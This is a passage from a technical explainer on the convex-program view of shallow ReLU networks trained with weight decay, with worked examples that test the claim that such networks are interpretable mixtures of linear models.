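# Reading a trained neural network as a convex mixture of linear models

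## What is being claimed about shallow networks?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. A shallow network has a single layer of simple units, called neurons, between the input and the output. Even a shallow network is hard to read, because a few hundred neurons have a long table of weights and no single weight has an obvious meaning. The electrical engineers Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen think that one common type of shallow network is easier to read than it looks. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), they proved a theorem about training such networks and concluded that the networks are equivalent to "sparse mixtures of linear models".

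Later papers used stronger wording. In *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci (2023) worked through an example with three data points and described the network as a "convex mixture of linear models", in which each linear model predicts on its own subset of the data. They acknowledged that the usual training process is hard to interpret, but said that their reformulation shows the best network as a "fully transparent convex model". *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning* (Zeger and Pilanci, 2026) presents the same three-point example to signal-processing engineers. It calls the network "interpretable from a signal processing perspective" and a "mixture of linear models", without the word "convex".

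Interpretability was a goal from the start. Ergen and Pilanci (2020) put "Interpretable Models" in the subtitle of *Convex Geometry of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Pilanci's April 2024 talk, *Hidden convexity of deep neural networks*, promised "exact and transparent Lasso formulations", and *ConvexECG*, a 2024 paper on heart monitoring, has "explainable" networks in its title. Pilanci (2023) gave the motive most plainly in a lecture, *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, complaining that with deep networks it is "hard to interpret what the model is actually learning" and showing a traffic light that a network labelled an oven after someone changed eleven pixels. Pilanci added that older methods such as least squares "are understood extremely well". If a network turns out to be equivalent to one of those older methods, that understanding might carry over.

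### Linear models and ReLU neurons

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. For an input x and a weight vector w, both with d entries, the output is the dot product x·w. If a linear model of house prices has weight 3 on floor area and weight −2 on age, one more square metre adds 3 to the predicted price, whatever the age of the house. Linear models appeal to people who want to understand a prediction because each weight has the same effect for every input.

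A ReLU neuron (for "rectified linear unit") is a linear model with a cut-off. It computes x·u for its own weight vector u, passes the result on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. In symbols the output is (x·u)+, where (t)+ stands for the larger of t and 0. The inputs with x·u = 0 form a line through the origin if there are two features, and a flat surface called a hyperplane if there are more. On one side of it, a region called a half-space, the neuron is on and behaves exactly like a linear model. On the other side it is off and contributes nothing. (Adding a constant feature, always equal to 1, to every input lets the boundary move away from the origin.)

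A shallow ReLU network with m neurons multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight α and adds up:

f(x) = (x·u_1)+ α_1 + (x·u_2)+ α_2 + … + (x·u_m)+ α_m

For example, a network might have two input features and two neurons, with u_1 = (1, 0), α_1 = 2, u_2 = (0, 1) and α_2 = −1. At the input (3, 1) both neurons are on and the output is 2·3 − 1 = 5. At (3, −2) only neuron 1 is on, and the output is 6. Wherever both are on, the network is the linear model with weights (2, −1).

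Every shallow ReLU network is piecewise linear, which is undisputed. Pilanci and Ergen make the stronger claim that training one with a standard penalty amounts to choosing a few linear models from a finite list, and that this list depends on the training inputs but not on the labels.

### Training, convexity and the lasso

Training needs n examples, each an input x_j with a label y_j. Pilanci and Ergen mostly study the squared loss with weight decay, which means that the computer looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

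½ · (sum over examples of (f(x_j) − y_j)²) + (β/2) · (sum over neurons of ‖u_j‖² + α_j²)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u. The left-hand part measures the error on the training data. The right-hand part is weight decay, a charge for large weights, and the number β > 0 sets how heavy the charge is. (The scaling varies between papers. Zeger and Pilanci leave out the ½ in front of the penalty, so the same β weighs twice as much in their version.)

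This sum is not a convex function of the weights. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. In a convex problem every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor one. A network with one neuron, trained on one example with x = 1 and y = 1 and with β = 0.1, shows that the sum lacks this property. The weights u = 2, α = 0.5 fit the example perfectly, so the sum is just the weight decay, 0.2125. The weights u = 0.5, α = 2 give the same result. Halfway between them, at u = α = 1.25, the sum is about 0.314, which is higher than at either end and therefore impossible for a convex function.

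Because of the hump, gradient descent, the standard method of taking small downhill steps, can miss the best total for this tiny problem, which is 0.095. If it starts at u = −1, the neuron is off at the only example, so small changes to the weights don't affect the error, and weight decay just shrinks both weights towards zero. The total ends up at 0.5. The result therefore depends on where the run starts. Ergen and Pilanci count it as a main advantage of convex problems that the result doesn't depend on starting points, step sizes and similar settings.

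The convex problem that they put in place of this one belongs to a family that statisticians know well. Its simplest member is the lasso, a linear regression with a charge on the absolute size of the weights. With a matrix A of features and a weight vector z, the lasso minimises

½‖Az − y‖² + β(|z_1| + |z_2| + …)

The penalty on absolute values sets some weights to exactly zero. For a single weight z, minimising ½(z − a)² + β|z| with β = 1 gives z = 2 when a = 3, and z = 0 when a = 0.8. A squared penalty of ½z² would instead give 1.5 and 0.4, because it shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

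The group lasso applies the same idea to whole blocks of weights. It splits z into vectors z_1, z_2 and so on, and minimises

½‖Az − y‖² + β(‖z_1‖ + ‖z_2‖ + …)

Now each block is either kept or set to zero as a whole. With β = 1 and a single block pulled towards (3, 4), which has length 5, the answer is (2.4, 3.2), which has the same direction but is one unit shorter. A block pulled towards (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, becomes (0, 0). In the network setting, each block holds the weights of one linear model, so setting a block to zero removes that model from the mixture, which is what "sparse" means in the 2020 phrase.

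Weight decay is a squared penalty, which in ordinary regression sets no coefficients to zero. Surprisingly, Pilanci and Ergen derive from it a penalty that removes whole linear models. The first step of their proof shows why: a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other.

### Earlier convex formulations

Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues found a convex problem behind neural networks before Pilanci and Ergen did. Their 2005 paper, *Convex Neural Networks*, considers a network that contains every possible neuron at once. Every possible weight vector is already present in such a network, so training only has to set the output weights, which is a convex problem. A lasso-type penalty on the output weights makes nearly all of them zero, and for one common loss function Bengio and colleagues proved that n + 1 neurons are enough, where n is the number of training examples.

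The convex problem has infinitely many variables, so Bengio and colleagues proposed adding neurons one at a time and stopping when no further neuron could help. But finding the best neuron to add is hard. For the on/off neurons they analysed, it takes on the order of n³ steps with two input features. It is NP-hard as the number of features grows, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

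Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, developed the theory for ReLU and other neurons. An optimal function needs at most n of the infinitely many possible neurons, but Bach pointed out that nobody knows in advance which ones. He looked for an algorithm that would provably find them in a reasonable time, but did not find one and left open whether one exists.

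Bengio and colleagues wanted to understand why large networks seem to depend so little on their starting weights, and Bach wanted to know how well networks generalise from limited data. Neither work set out to make networks readable, and their formulations would be of limited help for that because they allow infinitely many possible neurons. Pilanci and Ergen reduced these to a finite number of groups by putting together all neurons that are on for the same training points. This lets them speak of a list of linear models, each with its own part of the data.

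### Faithful and transparent

Whether such a list explains a network depends on what one asks of an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithful interpretations, which reflect how the model arrives at its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. Researchers often conflate the two, but an interpretation can be plausible without being faithful. A judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false account of it may be in the worst position. Jacovi and Goldberg also warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has tested it, and the same applies when a model's inventors call it fully transparent.

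Researchers use stricter and looser standards of faithfulness. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) requires the internal steps of an explanation to match the model's, at least on a stated range of data. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires only that the outputs agree to within a fixed error on the inputs of a given task. The looser standard is the natural starting point for the claim about linear models, because that claim comes with a formula that yields numbers. In this sense, a description is faithful if it gives the network's outputs on the inputs it claims to cover.

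Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* acknowledges that any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one. A table of the network's weights copied out under new names would also be faithful. A fuller criterion has to include the reader as well, so a description should also be transparent, meaning that a person can follow it and use it to predict what the network will do.

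Ergen and Pilanci do not define "interpretable". Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand its training method, for example through a proof that the method always reaches the same solution. Since Ergen and Pilanci contrast their convex model with an opaque training process, they probably mean something close to algorithmic transparency, together with a good deal of decomposability. The definition used here is closer to simulatability and is stricter.

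Interpretability also requires more than linearity. Lipton accepted that a sparse linear model, such as one produced by the lasso, is easier to follow than a dense one, but denied that linear models are inherently interpretable, because one with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can change sign depending on whether the model also includes age.

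Someone told that a network "is" a mixture of linear models may be hoping for any of four things, the most modest of which is that the mixture gives the right outputs on the training data. Pilanci and Ergen's theorem applies directly to this case because it groups neurons by the training points that activate them.

A new patient or photograph is not among the training points, so the description needs a rule for choosing which linear models apply to it in order to give the right output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest judging faithfulness by degree and by region of the input space, which allows for a description that is exact in some regions and unreliable in others.

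A reader may also want a correct account of what training produced. The theorem concerns the best possible weights, but engineers mostly use gradient descent, which may not find them. In the one-neuron example above, it stopped at 0.5 when 0.095 was achievable. Even at the optimum, several different mixtures could fit equally well, which would make it unclear in what sense any one of them is the account of the network.

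Finally, a person may want an explanation they can use, for example to foresee a mistake or to decide when not to trust the network. An exact explanation may still be hard to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand, and the evaluation scheme in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) accordingly scores human understanding separately from faithfulness. An explanation can also be useful without being exact. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would give a false account of the model's reasoning. For linear models, the main worry is size. The small colour images on which Pilanci tests convex training have 3,072 features each, so a mixture of twenty linear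 models could contain 61,440 weights.

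## How does training a shallow network become a convex problem?

Pilanci and Ergen's original proof uses convex duality. Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, gave a shorter proof that uses little more than the triangle inequality. It rescales each neuron, groups the neurons by the set of training points on which they are active, and merges the neurons within each group. The resulting problem is a group lasso with extra linear constraints.

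Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y be the list of their labels. For a neuron with weights u, the vector Xu contains the n dot products of u with the inputs, and (Xu)+ sets the negative ones to zero. So (Xu)+ lists the neuron's outputs on the training data, and the sum that training minimises becomes

½‖(Xu_1)+ α_1 + … + (Xu_m)+ α_m − y‖² + (β/2)(‖u_1‖² + α_1² + … + ‖u_m‖² + α_m²)

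### Rescaling the neurons

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights u by any γ > 0 and dividing its output weight α by γ leaves its output unchanged, but changes its weight decay penalty to (β/2)(γ²‖u‖² + α²/γ²). This penalty is smallest when the two terms are equal, at γ² = |α|/‖u‖, where it equals β‖u‖|α|.

In the earlier example with one neuron and one data point (x = 1, y = 1, β = 0.1), the weights u = 2 and α = 0.5 give a training objective of 0.2125. The weights u = α = 1 compute the same function but lower the objective to 0.1.

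At a global optimum, every neuron is balanced in this way, because otherwise rescaling it would lower the total. The penalty β‖u_j‖|α_j| can therefore replace weight decay without changing the minimum total. We can also move |α_j| inside the ReLU by defining z_j = |α_j|u_j. Neuron j then contributes (Xz_j)+ or −(Xz_j)+, depending on the sign of α_j, and its penalty is β‖z_j‖.

Each neuron is now a single vector with a plus or minus sign, penalized by its length rather than its squared length. This is the group lasso penalty, which is why weight decay can set all of a neuron's weights to zero.

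### Activation patterns and cones

The problem is still not convex because of the ReLU. ICLR Blogposts' *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, a 2024 explainer, gives an example with a single neuron that has one weight w, no output weight and no weight decay. There are two training points: x = −1 with label 1, and x = 1 with label 0.5. If w is positive, the neuron is on only at the second point, and the squared error is 1 + (w − 0.5)², which has a minimum of 1. If w is negative, the neuron is on only at the first point, and the error is (−w − 1)² + 0.25, which has a minimum of 0.25. Gradient descent that starts with a positive w will converge to the worse minimum.

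On either side of zero, though, the error is an ordinary parabola. The non-convexity comes entirely from the neuron switching on and off.

With more features the picture is similar. Take any weight vector u and note at which training points the neuron is on. This is its activation pattern, which Pilanci and Ergen write as a diagonal matrix D_i with a 1 for each point where the neuron is on and a 0 for each point where it is off. The weight vectors that produce the same pattern form an activation cone, and they satisfy

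(2D_i − I)Xu ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix 2D_i − I has +1 where the neuron is on and −1 where it is off. So the condition requires the dot product x_j·u to be at least zero at the "on" points and at most zero at the "off" points. Inside the cone the ReLU has no more decisions to make, and (Xu)+ = D_i X u, which is linear in u.

Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, list all the patterns for the three training points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For a neuron with weights (a, b), the dot products are a, b and a + b, which leaves six cases:

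| On at | Weights in the cone | Outputs (Xu)+ |
|---|---|---|
| no point | a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| point 1 | a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | (a, 0, 0) |
| points 1 and 3 | a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | (a, 0, a + b) |
| all points | a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | (a, b, a + b) |
| points 2 and 3 | a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b ≥ 0 | (0, b, a + b) |
| point 2 | a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0, a + b ≤ 0 | (0, b, 0) |

Three points have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but two of these patterns cannot occur here because the third point is the sum of the first two. A neuron that is on at the first two points is also on at the third, and a neuron that is off at the first two is also off at the third.

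Without the inequalities, the neuron in the one-weight example could be treated as on at both x = −1 and x = 1, and both points could be fitted at once by linear regression. No ReLU neuron with a nonzero weight is on at both points, so the inequalities leave only w = 0 for this pattern.

A weight vector on the border between two cones belongs to both, which is harmless because the neuron's output at the borderline point is zero either way. Some patterns, like the impossible one just described, have a cone that consists only of border. Mishkin and colleagues showed that every such cone lies inside a full-sized one, so it can be left off the list.

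### Merging neurons

Now suppose that two neurons z and z′ have the same sign and the same activation pattern. The cone contains their sum as well, so

(Xz)+ + (Xz′)+ = D_i X z + D_i X z′ = D_i X(z + z′) = (X(z + z′))+

A single neuron z + z′ therefore gives the same training outputs as the pair. By the triangle inequality, ‖z + z′‖ is at most ‖z‖ + ‖z′‖, so its penalty is no larger than the pair's.

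With the three points above, z = (1, 0) and z′ = (1, −1) are both in the cone for points 1 and 3. Their outputs are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and their lengths add up to about 2.41. The merged neuron (2, −1) has outputs (2, 0, 1) and a length of about 2.24.

The merged neuron matches the pair only on the training points. At the new input (−1, −2), the separate neurons output 0 and 1, while the merged one outputs 0. In an optimal network, however, two neurons with the same sign and pattern always point in the same direction, because otherwise merging them would make the penalty strictly smaller. Merging them therefore leaves the function unchanged at every input.

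Neurons of opposite sign do not merge like this. For example, if z = (1, 0) has a plus sign and z′ = (1, −1) has a minus sign, the two neurons together output (0, 0, 1) on the training points. A single neuron with weights z − z′ = (0, 1) outputs (0, 1, 1) instead, because (0, 1) lies outside the cone. So each pattern needs two vectors, one for positive neurons and one for negative neurons.

### The convex program

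After merging, a network has at most one positive and one negative neuron for each pattern. Call these v_i and w_i, and set them to zero if the network has no such neuron. If there are P patterns, training becomes the following problem:

minimise ½‖D_1 X(v_1 − w_1) + … + D_P X(v_P − w_P) − y‖² + β(‖v_1‖ + ‖w_1‖ + … + ‖v_P‖ + ‖w_P‖)

subject to (2D_i − I)X v_i ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)X w_i ≥ 0 for every i

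This problem is convex. The matrices D_i and X are fixed, so the predictions are linear in the unknown vectors, and the squared error of a linear prediction is convex. The lengths are also convex, and the constraints are linear inequalities. Each nonzero v_i or w_i is a linear piece, meaning it acts as an ordinary linear model on the training points that D_i selects and contributes nothing on the rest.

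Rescaling and merging turn any network into a candidate for this program with a total that is the same or lower. To go the other way, Pilanci and Ergen split each nonzero vector back into inner and outer weights:

u = v_i/√‖v_i‖ and α = √‖v_i‖ for each nonzero v_i

u = w_i/√‖w_i‖ and α = −√‖w_i‖ for each nonzero w_i

Multiplying the weights gives back the original vector, so the outputs on the training points are the same. The weight decay is (β/2)(‖v_i‖ + ‖v_i‖) = β‖v_i‖, which equals the penalty in the convex program. Since each problem can match or beat any objective value that the other reaches, their minimum objective values are equal.

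The network must have enough neurons to hold all the nonzero vectors. Let m* be the smallest number of nonzero vectors in any optimal solution of the convex program. Pilanci and Ergen prove (Theorem 1) that if m ≥ m*, the convex program and the network training problem have the same optimal value, and the formulas above turn an optimal solution with m* nonzero vectors into an optimal network with m* neurons. A narrower network cannot reach this value, because merging would then turn it into an optimal solution with fewer than m* nonzero vectors.

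Wang and colleagues used Carathéodory's theorem to show that m* is at most n + 1. Each neuron's outputs on the n training points form a point in n-dimensional space. After suitable scaling, the network's predictions are a weighted average of such points, and any weighted average of points in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. They also proved that every optimal network comes from the convex program, up to reordering, splitting and merging of neurons.

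The smallest example is again the single data point with x = 1, y = 1 and β = 0.1. The program reduces to minimising ½(v − 1)² + 0.1v over v ≥ 0, since a negative neuron would only increase the objective. The solution is v = 0.9, with an objective value of 0.095, the optimum that gradient descent did not reach when it started at u = −1. The formulas then give a neuron with u = α = √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

For Wang and colleagues' three points, with labels (1, 0, 0) and β = 0.1, the convex program has twelve vector variables, two for each pattern. Eleven of them are zero at the optimum. The remaining one is a positive linear piece with weights of about (0.86, −0.79), active at points 1 and 3. It predicts 0.86 for the first point and 0.07 for the third, while the prediction for the second is exactly 0. The equivalent neuron has inner weights of about (0.795, −0.732) and an output weight of about 1.080.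 The objective value is about 0.129 in both forms.

### The original proof by duality

Pilanci and Ergen reached the same program by a different route. They also begin by rescaling, but they give every inner weight vector length 1 at most, so that the penalty becomes β times the sum of the |α_j|. For fixed inner weights this is a lasso in the output weights, and every lasso has a dual problem. Here the dual looks for a vector q, with one entry per training point, which solves

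maximise ½‖y‖² − ½‖y − q‖², subject to |q·(Xu)+| ≤ β for every u of length at most 1

At the optimum, q is the vector of the network's errors on the training data. The constraint then means that no possible neuron's output matches these errors closely enough for adding it to reduce the prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

Any q that satisfies the constraint gives a lower bound on the training total of every network, however wide. For the single data point, q = 0.1 is allowed, because |0.1·(u)+| is at most 0.1 when u is between −1 and 1. The bound is ½ − ½·0.9² = 0.095, so no network can have a lower total than the one already found. Pilanci and Ergen point out that the dual can also show how far a network trained by gradient descent is from the best possible total.

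The dual has infinitely many constraints, one for each direction u. On the activation cone for D_i, q·(Xu)+ equals q·D_i X u, which is linear in u. Pilanci and Ergen therefore replace the infinite family with one convex constraint for each combination of pattern and sign. The dual of this finite problem has one vector for each constraint, and these vectors are the v_i and w_i of the convex program.

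So far we have shown only that the program's minimum value is a lower bound on the network's training objective. The formulas for turning v_i and w_i back into neurons produce a network that reaches this bound, so the two problems have the same minimum value.

The initial rescaling is essential here too. Ergen and Pilanci note that applying duality directly to the problem with weight decay gives a lower bound strictly below the true optimum.

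The merging proof is easier to follow and also works for a shortened list of patterns. Mishkin and colleagues' version requires only that the list include the patterns of an optimal network and that there be enough neurons to hold the solution. This matters because people usually sample some of the patterns at random.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires weight decay (β > 0). Both proofs rely on this penalty becoming a sum of lengths, and merging relies on the triangle inequality for those lengths. A different penalty may need a different program. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) studies another penalty and uses a program in which the same pattern can occur several times. According to the paper, this repetition has little effect under weight decay, where neurons with the same pattern and sign can merge without increasing the penalty.

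Zeger and Pilanci's overview writes the penalty without the ½. Rescaling then gives 2β‖u‖|α|, so the penalty in the convex program should be 2β per unit of length, but their version of the theorem still uses β. With the single data point and β = 0.1, the minimum is 0.18 for their network problem but 0.095 for their convex program. The general formulas in the ICLR Blogposts explainer have the same mismatch. This scaling error does not affect the argument, but anyone who copies the formulas into code should double β in the convex program.

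Theorem 1 describes only networks at a global optimum, so it does not describe the network that results when training ends without reaching one, as in the one-neuron example.

The training inputs must also be fixed in advance. Each matrix D_i records which of those inputs activate a neuron, so a new training example can split a cone in two and lengthen the list of matrices.

The loss can be any function that is convex in the predictions, because rescaling and merging don't change the predictions. Pilanci and Ergen extend the theorem to all such losses, including the hinge loss that is common in classification. Ergen and Pilanci's 2023 paper also covers some relatives of the ReLU, such as the absolute value. For neurons with a bias, it includes the bias in the vector whose length the program penalises.

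### How many patterns are there?

The program has two vectors for every pattern, so its size depends on P, the number of patterns. In the space of weight vectors, each training point x_j defines a hyperplane x_j·u = 0 through the origin. A neuron's response to that point switches on or off as its weight vector u crosses the hyperplane. The activation cones are the regions between these hyperplanes. With two features, the hyperplanes are lines, and n different lines through the origin divide the plane into 2n wedges.

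The general formula depends on the rank r of the data matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the training inputs. Weight directions at right angles to all the data have no effect on Xu, so they create no new patterns. For r ≤ n,

P ≤ 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. The two sides are equal if the hyperplanes are in general position, which means roughly that they have no special alignments.

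For three points and rank 2, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, the number in the table above. Ergen and Pilanci's three-point example, with inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), has only four patterns because the first two inputs lie in the same direction, so every neuron is on at both or off at both. A neuron with a bias can separate them. For example, one with weights (1, 1) and bias −5 is off at (2, 2) and on at (3, 3). Adding a bias raises the rank by at most one.

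The count grows quickly with the rank:

| Training points n | Rank r | Largest possible number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,393 | 3 | about 5.7 million |
| 100 | 10 | about 3.8 trillion |

For 100 random points in 10 dimensions, the ICLR Blogposts explainer gives the number of patterns as "close to" 10^25. This must be a mistake, because even the simpler and looser upper bound it quotes, 2r(e(n−1)/r)^r, where e is about 2.718, comes to about 4 × 10^15.

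When the rank equals the number of training points, the formula gives 2^n, so every pattern can occur. This can easily happen with a small set of training images, since each image often has more pixels than there are images in the set.

### The cost of solving the program

With d features, the program has 2dP unknowns and 2nP linear inequalities. For 2,393 points with three features and rank 3, that means up to 34 million unknowns and 27 billion inequalities. A full list of patterns can therefore be unwieldy even when the rank is very low.

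Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard solver by order d³r³(n/r)^(3r). For a fixed rank r, this is polynomial in the number of training points n, but r appears in the exponent. Doubling n multiplies the bound by 512 at rank 3 and by about a billion at rank 10. Mishkin and colleagues therefore call the full program infeasible in practice except for special cases with low-rank data.

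The convex program is still a large improvement on the best earlier method for finding a global optimum, which tried every combination of patterns for all m neurons together and took time of the order of 2^m n^(dm). With six patterns and two signs, ten neurons have 12^10 possible assignments, or about 62 billion. The convex program needs only twelve vectors, because it lists the patterns of a single neuron and the penalty determines which ones are used.

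These results are compatible with well-known proofs that training neural networks is NP-hard, largely because those proofs concern different problems. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (2023) notes that earlier work on hardness mainly studied training without regularisation. Zeger and Pilanci add that unregularised training can be NP-hard even for a fixed number of features, but that it too can be solved in polynomial time once the network is wide enough. Theorem 1 assumes weight decay and sufficient width, which therefore remove a source of difficulty.

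Pilanci and Ergen acknowledge that, for data of full rank, the exponential dependence on the number of features is unavoidable unless P = NP (P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time). The convex program thus partly provides the algorithm that Bach was looking for, but only for data whose rank stays small.

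## Which linear model acts on which data, and in what sense are they mixed?

Ergen and Pilanci use three training points, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0), to show which linear piece acts on which data, but they don't specify the labels. With the labels 4, 6 and −1, the program is small enough to solve by hand.

### Two pieces for three points

A neuron with weights (a, b) is on at the first two points if a + b is positive, and on at the third if a is positive. Apart from "off everywhere", this leaves three patterns: all three points, the first two, and the third only. Let v_1 and w_1 be the positive and negative pieces for all three points, v_2 and w_2 those for the first two, and v_3 and w_3 those for the third. The predictions are then

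f(2, 2) = (2, 2)·(v_1 − w_1) + (2, 2)·(v_2 − w_2)

f(3, 3) = (3, 3)·(v_1 − w_1) + (3, 3)·(v_2 − w_2)

f(1, 0) = (1, 0)·(v_1 − w_1) + (1, 0)·(v_3 − w_3)

As the penalty strength β tends to zero, the optimal network approaches the one that fits the labels exactly with the smallest total length of its pieces. For these labels it has one positive piece, v = (0, 2), and one negative piece, w = (1, −1):

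f(x) = (2x_2)+ − (x_1 − x_2)+

The positive piece outputs 4, 6 and 0 on the training points, and the negative piece subtracts 0, 0 and 1. The two pieces have lengths 2 and √2, so the penalty is 2 + √2, or about 3.41.

No network whose pieces have a total length below 3.41 fits the labels. For any neuron with weights of length 1, half its output at (2, 2) minus √2 times its output at (1, 0) lies between −1 and 1. If the pieces of a network have total length L, the same combination of its predictions is therefore at most L. For the labels, this combination is ½·4 − √2·(−1) ≈ 3.41.

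The result seems to match Ergen and Pilanci's description, in which the term v_2 − w_2 is "responsible for predicting on the subset" made up of the first two points, and v_3 − w_3 is responsible for the third. If we take (0, 2) as v_2 and (1, −1) as w_3, the linear model 2x_2 predicts the first two points and −(x_1 − x_2) predicts the third.

### The same optimum as a single linear model

However, both pieces lie on borders between activation cones. The dot product of (0, 2) with the third point is zero, so this piece belongs to the cone for "all three points" as well as the one for "the first two". Likewise, (1, −1) has a dot product of zero with each of the first two points, so it belongs to the cones for "all three points" and "the third only". Pilanci and Ergen define a neuron as on when the dot product is zero or more, so under their definition both pieces have the pattern "all three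 points".

We can therefore assign them as v_1 = (0, 2) and w_1 = (1, −1) and set everything else to zero. The objective value and the training predictions stay the same, but the description now contains a single linear model, v_1 − w_1 = (−1, 3), or −x_1 + 3x_2. This model fits every training point: −2 + 6 = 4, −3 + 9 = 6, and −1 + 0 = −1.

So the same optimum reads either as two specialised linear models or as one linear model for the whole dataset. Both readings are exact on the training data, but neither is reliable elsewhere:

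| Input | 2x_2 | −(x_1 − x_2) | −x_1 + 3x_2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), training | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 3), training | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0), training | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 2), new | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1), new | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1), new | −2 | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| (−2, −1), new | −2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting w from v to get a single linear model is valid only where both pieces are on. At (1, 2) the negative piece is off, so the network gives 4 but the single model gives 5. At (2, 1) both pieces are on, so the single model matches the network and neither specialised model does. At (−2, −1) both pieces are off, and none of the three linear models matches the network.

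The patterns alone cannot settle which model to use for a new input. Each matrix D_i has one diagonal entry per training point and none for any other point. Ergen and Pilanci call these matrices "fixed gates", but they are gates for the training set only. The missing rule comes from Pilanci and Ergen's theorem, which turns each piece back into a neuron. Multiplying that neuron's inner and outer weights gives

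f(x) = (x·v_1)+ + … + (x·v_P)+ − (x·w_1)+ − … − (x·w_P)+

We therefore have to use each piece v_i itself to determine where it contributes, which is at every x where x·v_i is positive. The formula then no longer uses the pattern labels, so it doesn't matter which pattern we assign the borderline pieces to.

With this rule, the description is faithful at every input because it is the network's own formula with the two layers of weights multiplied together. Faithfulness is therefore almost automatic, and any explanatory value must come from something else, such as a small number of pieces.

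Zeger and Pilanci obscure this point when they treat the difference v_i − w_i as a linear model "corresponding to a single neuron". In the example, the difference is (−1, 3), but two neurons produce it, and they switch off along different lines. A single neuron with weights (−1, 3) would be off at (1, 0), so it could not predict −1 there.

### Why the pieces end up on the borders

The borderline case does not depend on the chosen labels. Suppose a neuron is on only at the first two points, for example with weights (−1, 3). Its outputs are 4, 6 and 0. The weights (0, 2) give the same outputs but have length 2 instead of 3.16. For any neuron with this pattern and weights (a, b), the weights (0, a + b) give the same training outputs and are shorter. If a neuron is on only at the third point, (a, −a) gives the same training outputs as (a, b) and is shorter. For example, (1, −1) can replace (1,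 −3).

With these three inputs, no optimal piece lies strictly inside the cone for "the first two" or the cone for "the third only", whatever the labels or the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the piece to the border, where it also counts as a piece for all three points. Ergen and Pilanci chose these two patterns to illustrate how a term can be responsible for a subset, but the program doesn't need either pattern.

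In the same paper, Ergen and Pilanci prove a more general result for data they call "spike-free". A data matrix is spike-free if the possible outputs of ReLU neurons of length at most 1 are exactly the non-negative outputs of linear models of length at most 1. For such data, the program needs only the pattern "on everywhere" and reduces to what they call "a simple mixture of two linear models", one positive and one negative. One example they give is whitened data (the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another) with at least as many features as training points. The substitutions above show that their three points are also spike-free, so the general result covers them.

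On spike-free data, the single linear model v − w therefore reproduces every training prediction of the optimal network. If v and w are both nonzero, the network is still nonlinear, but no one could tell from its training predictions alone.

### Pieces that overlap

The first example is atypical because only one piece makes a nonzero contribution at each training point, which makes it easy to say which piece predicts what. Wang and colleagues' three points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), show the more general behaviour if we label each of them 1. No linear model fits these labels, because one that outputs 1 at the first two points must output 2 at their sum, (1, 1).

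As β tends to zero, the optimum has three positive pieces, (½, ½), (½, −½) and (−½, ½):

f(x) = ½(x_1 + x_2)+ + ½(x_1 − x_2)+ + ½(x_2 − x_1)+

Each piece has length 0.71, so the objective value is about 2.12. The dual vector (√2, √2, −1/√2) gives an equal lower bound, so this is the minimum.

| Training point | ½(x_1 + x_2)+ | ½(x_1 − x_2)+ | ½(x_2 − x_1)+ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
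| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 0), two pieces are active and each contributes half of the prediction. One of them, ½(x_1 − x_2)+, predicts 0.5 on its own, while the label is 1. Yet this piece is positive only at this training point, so by the paper's wording it should be responsible for predicting there.

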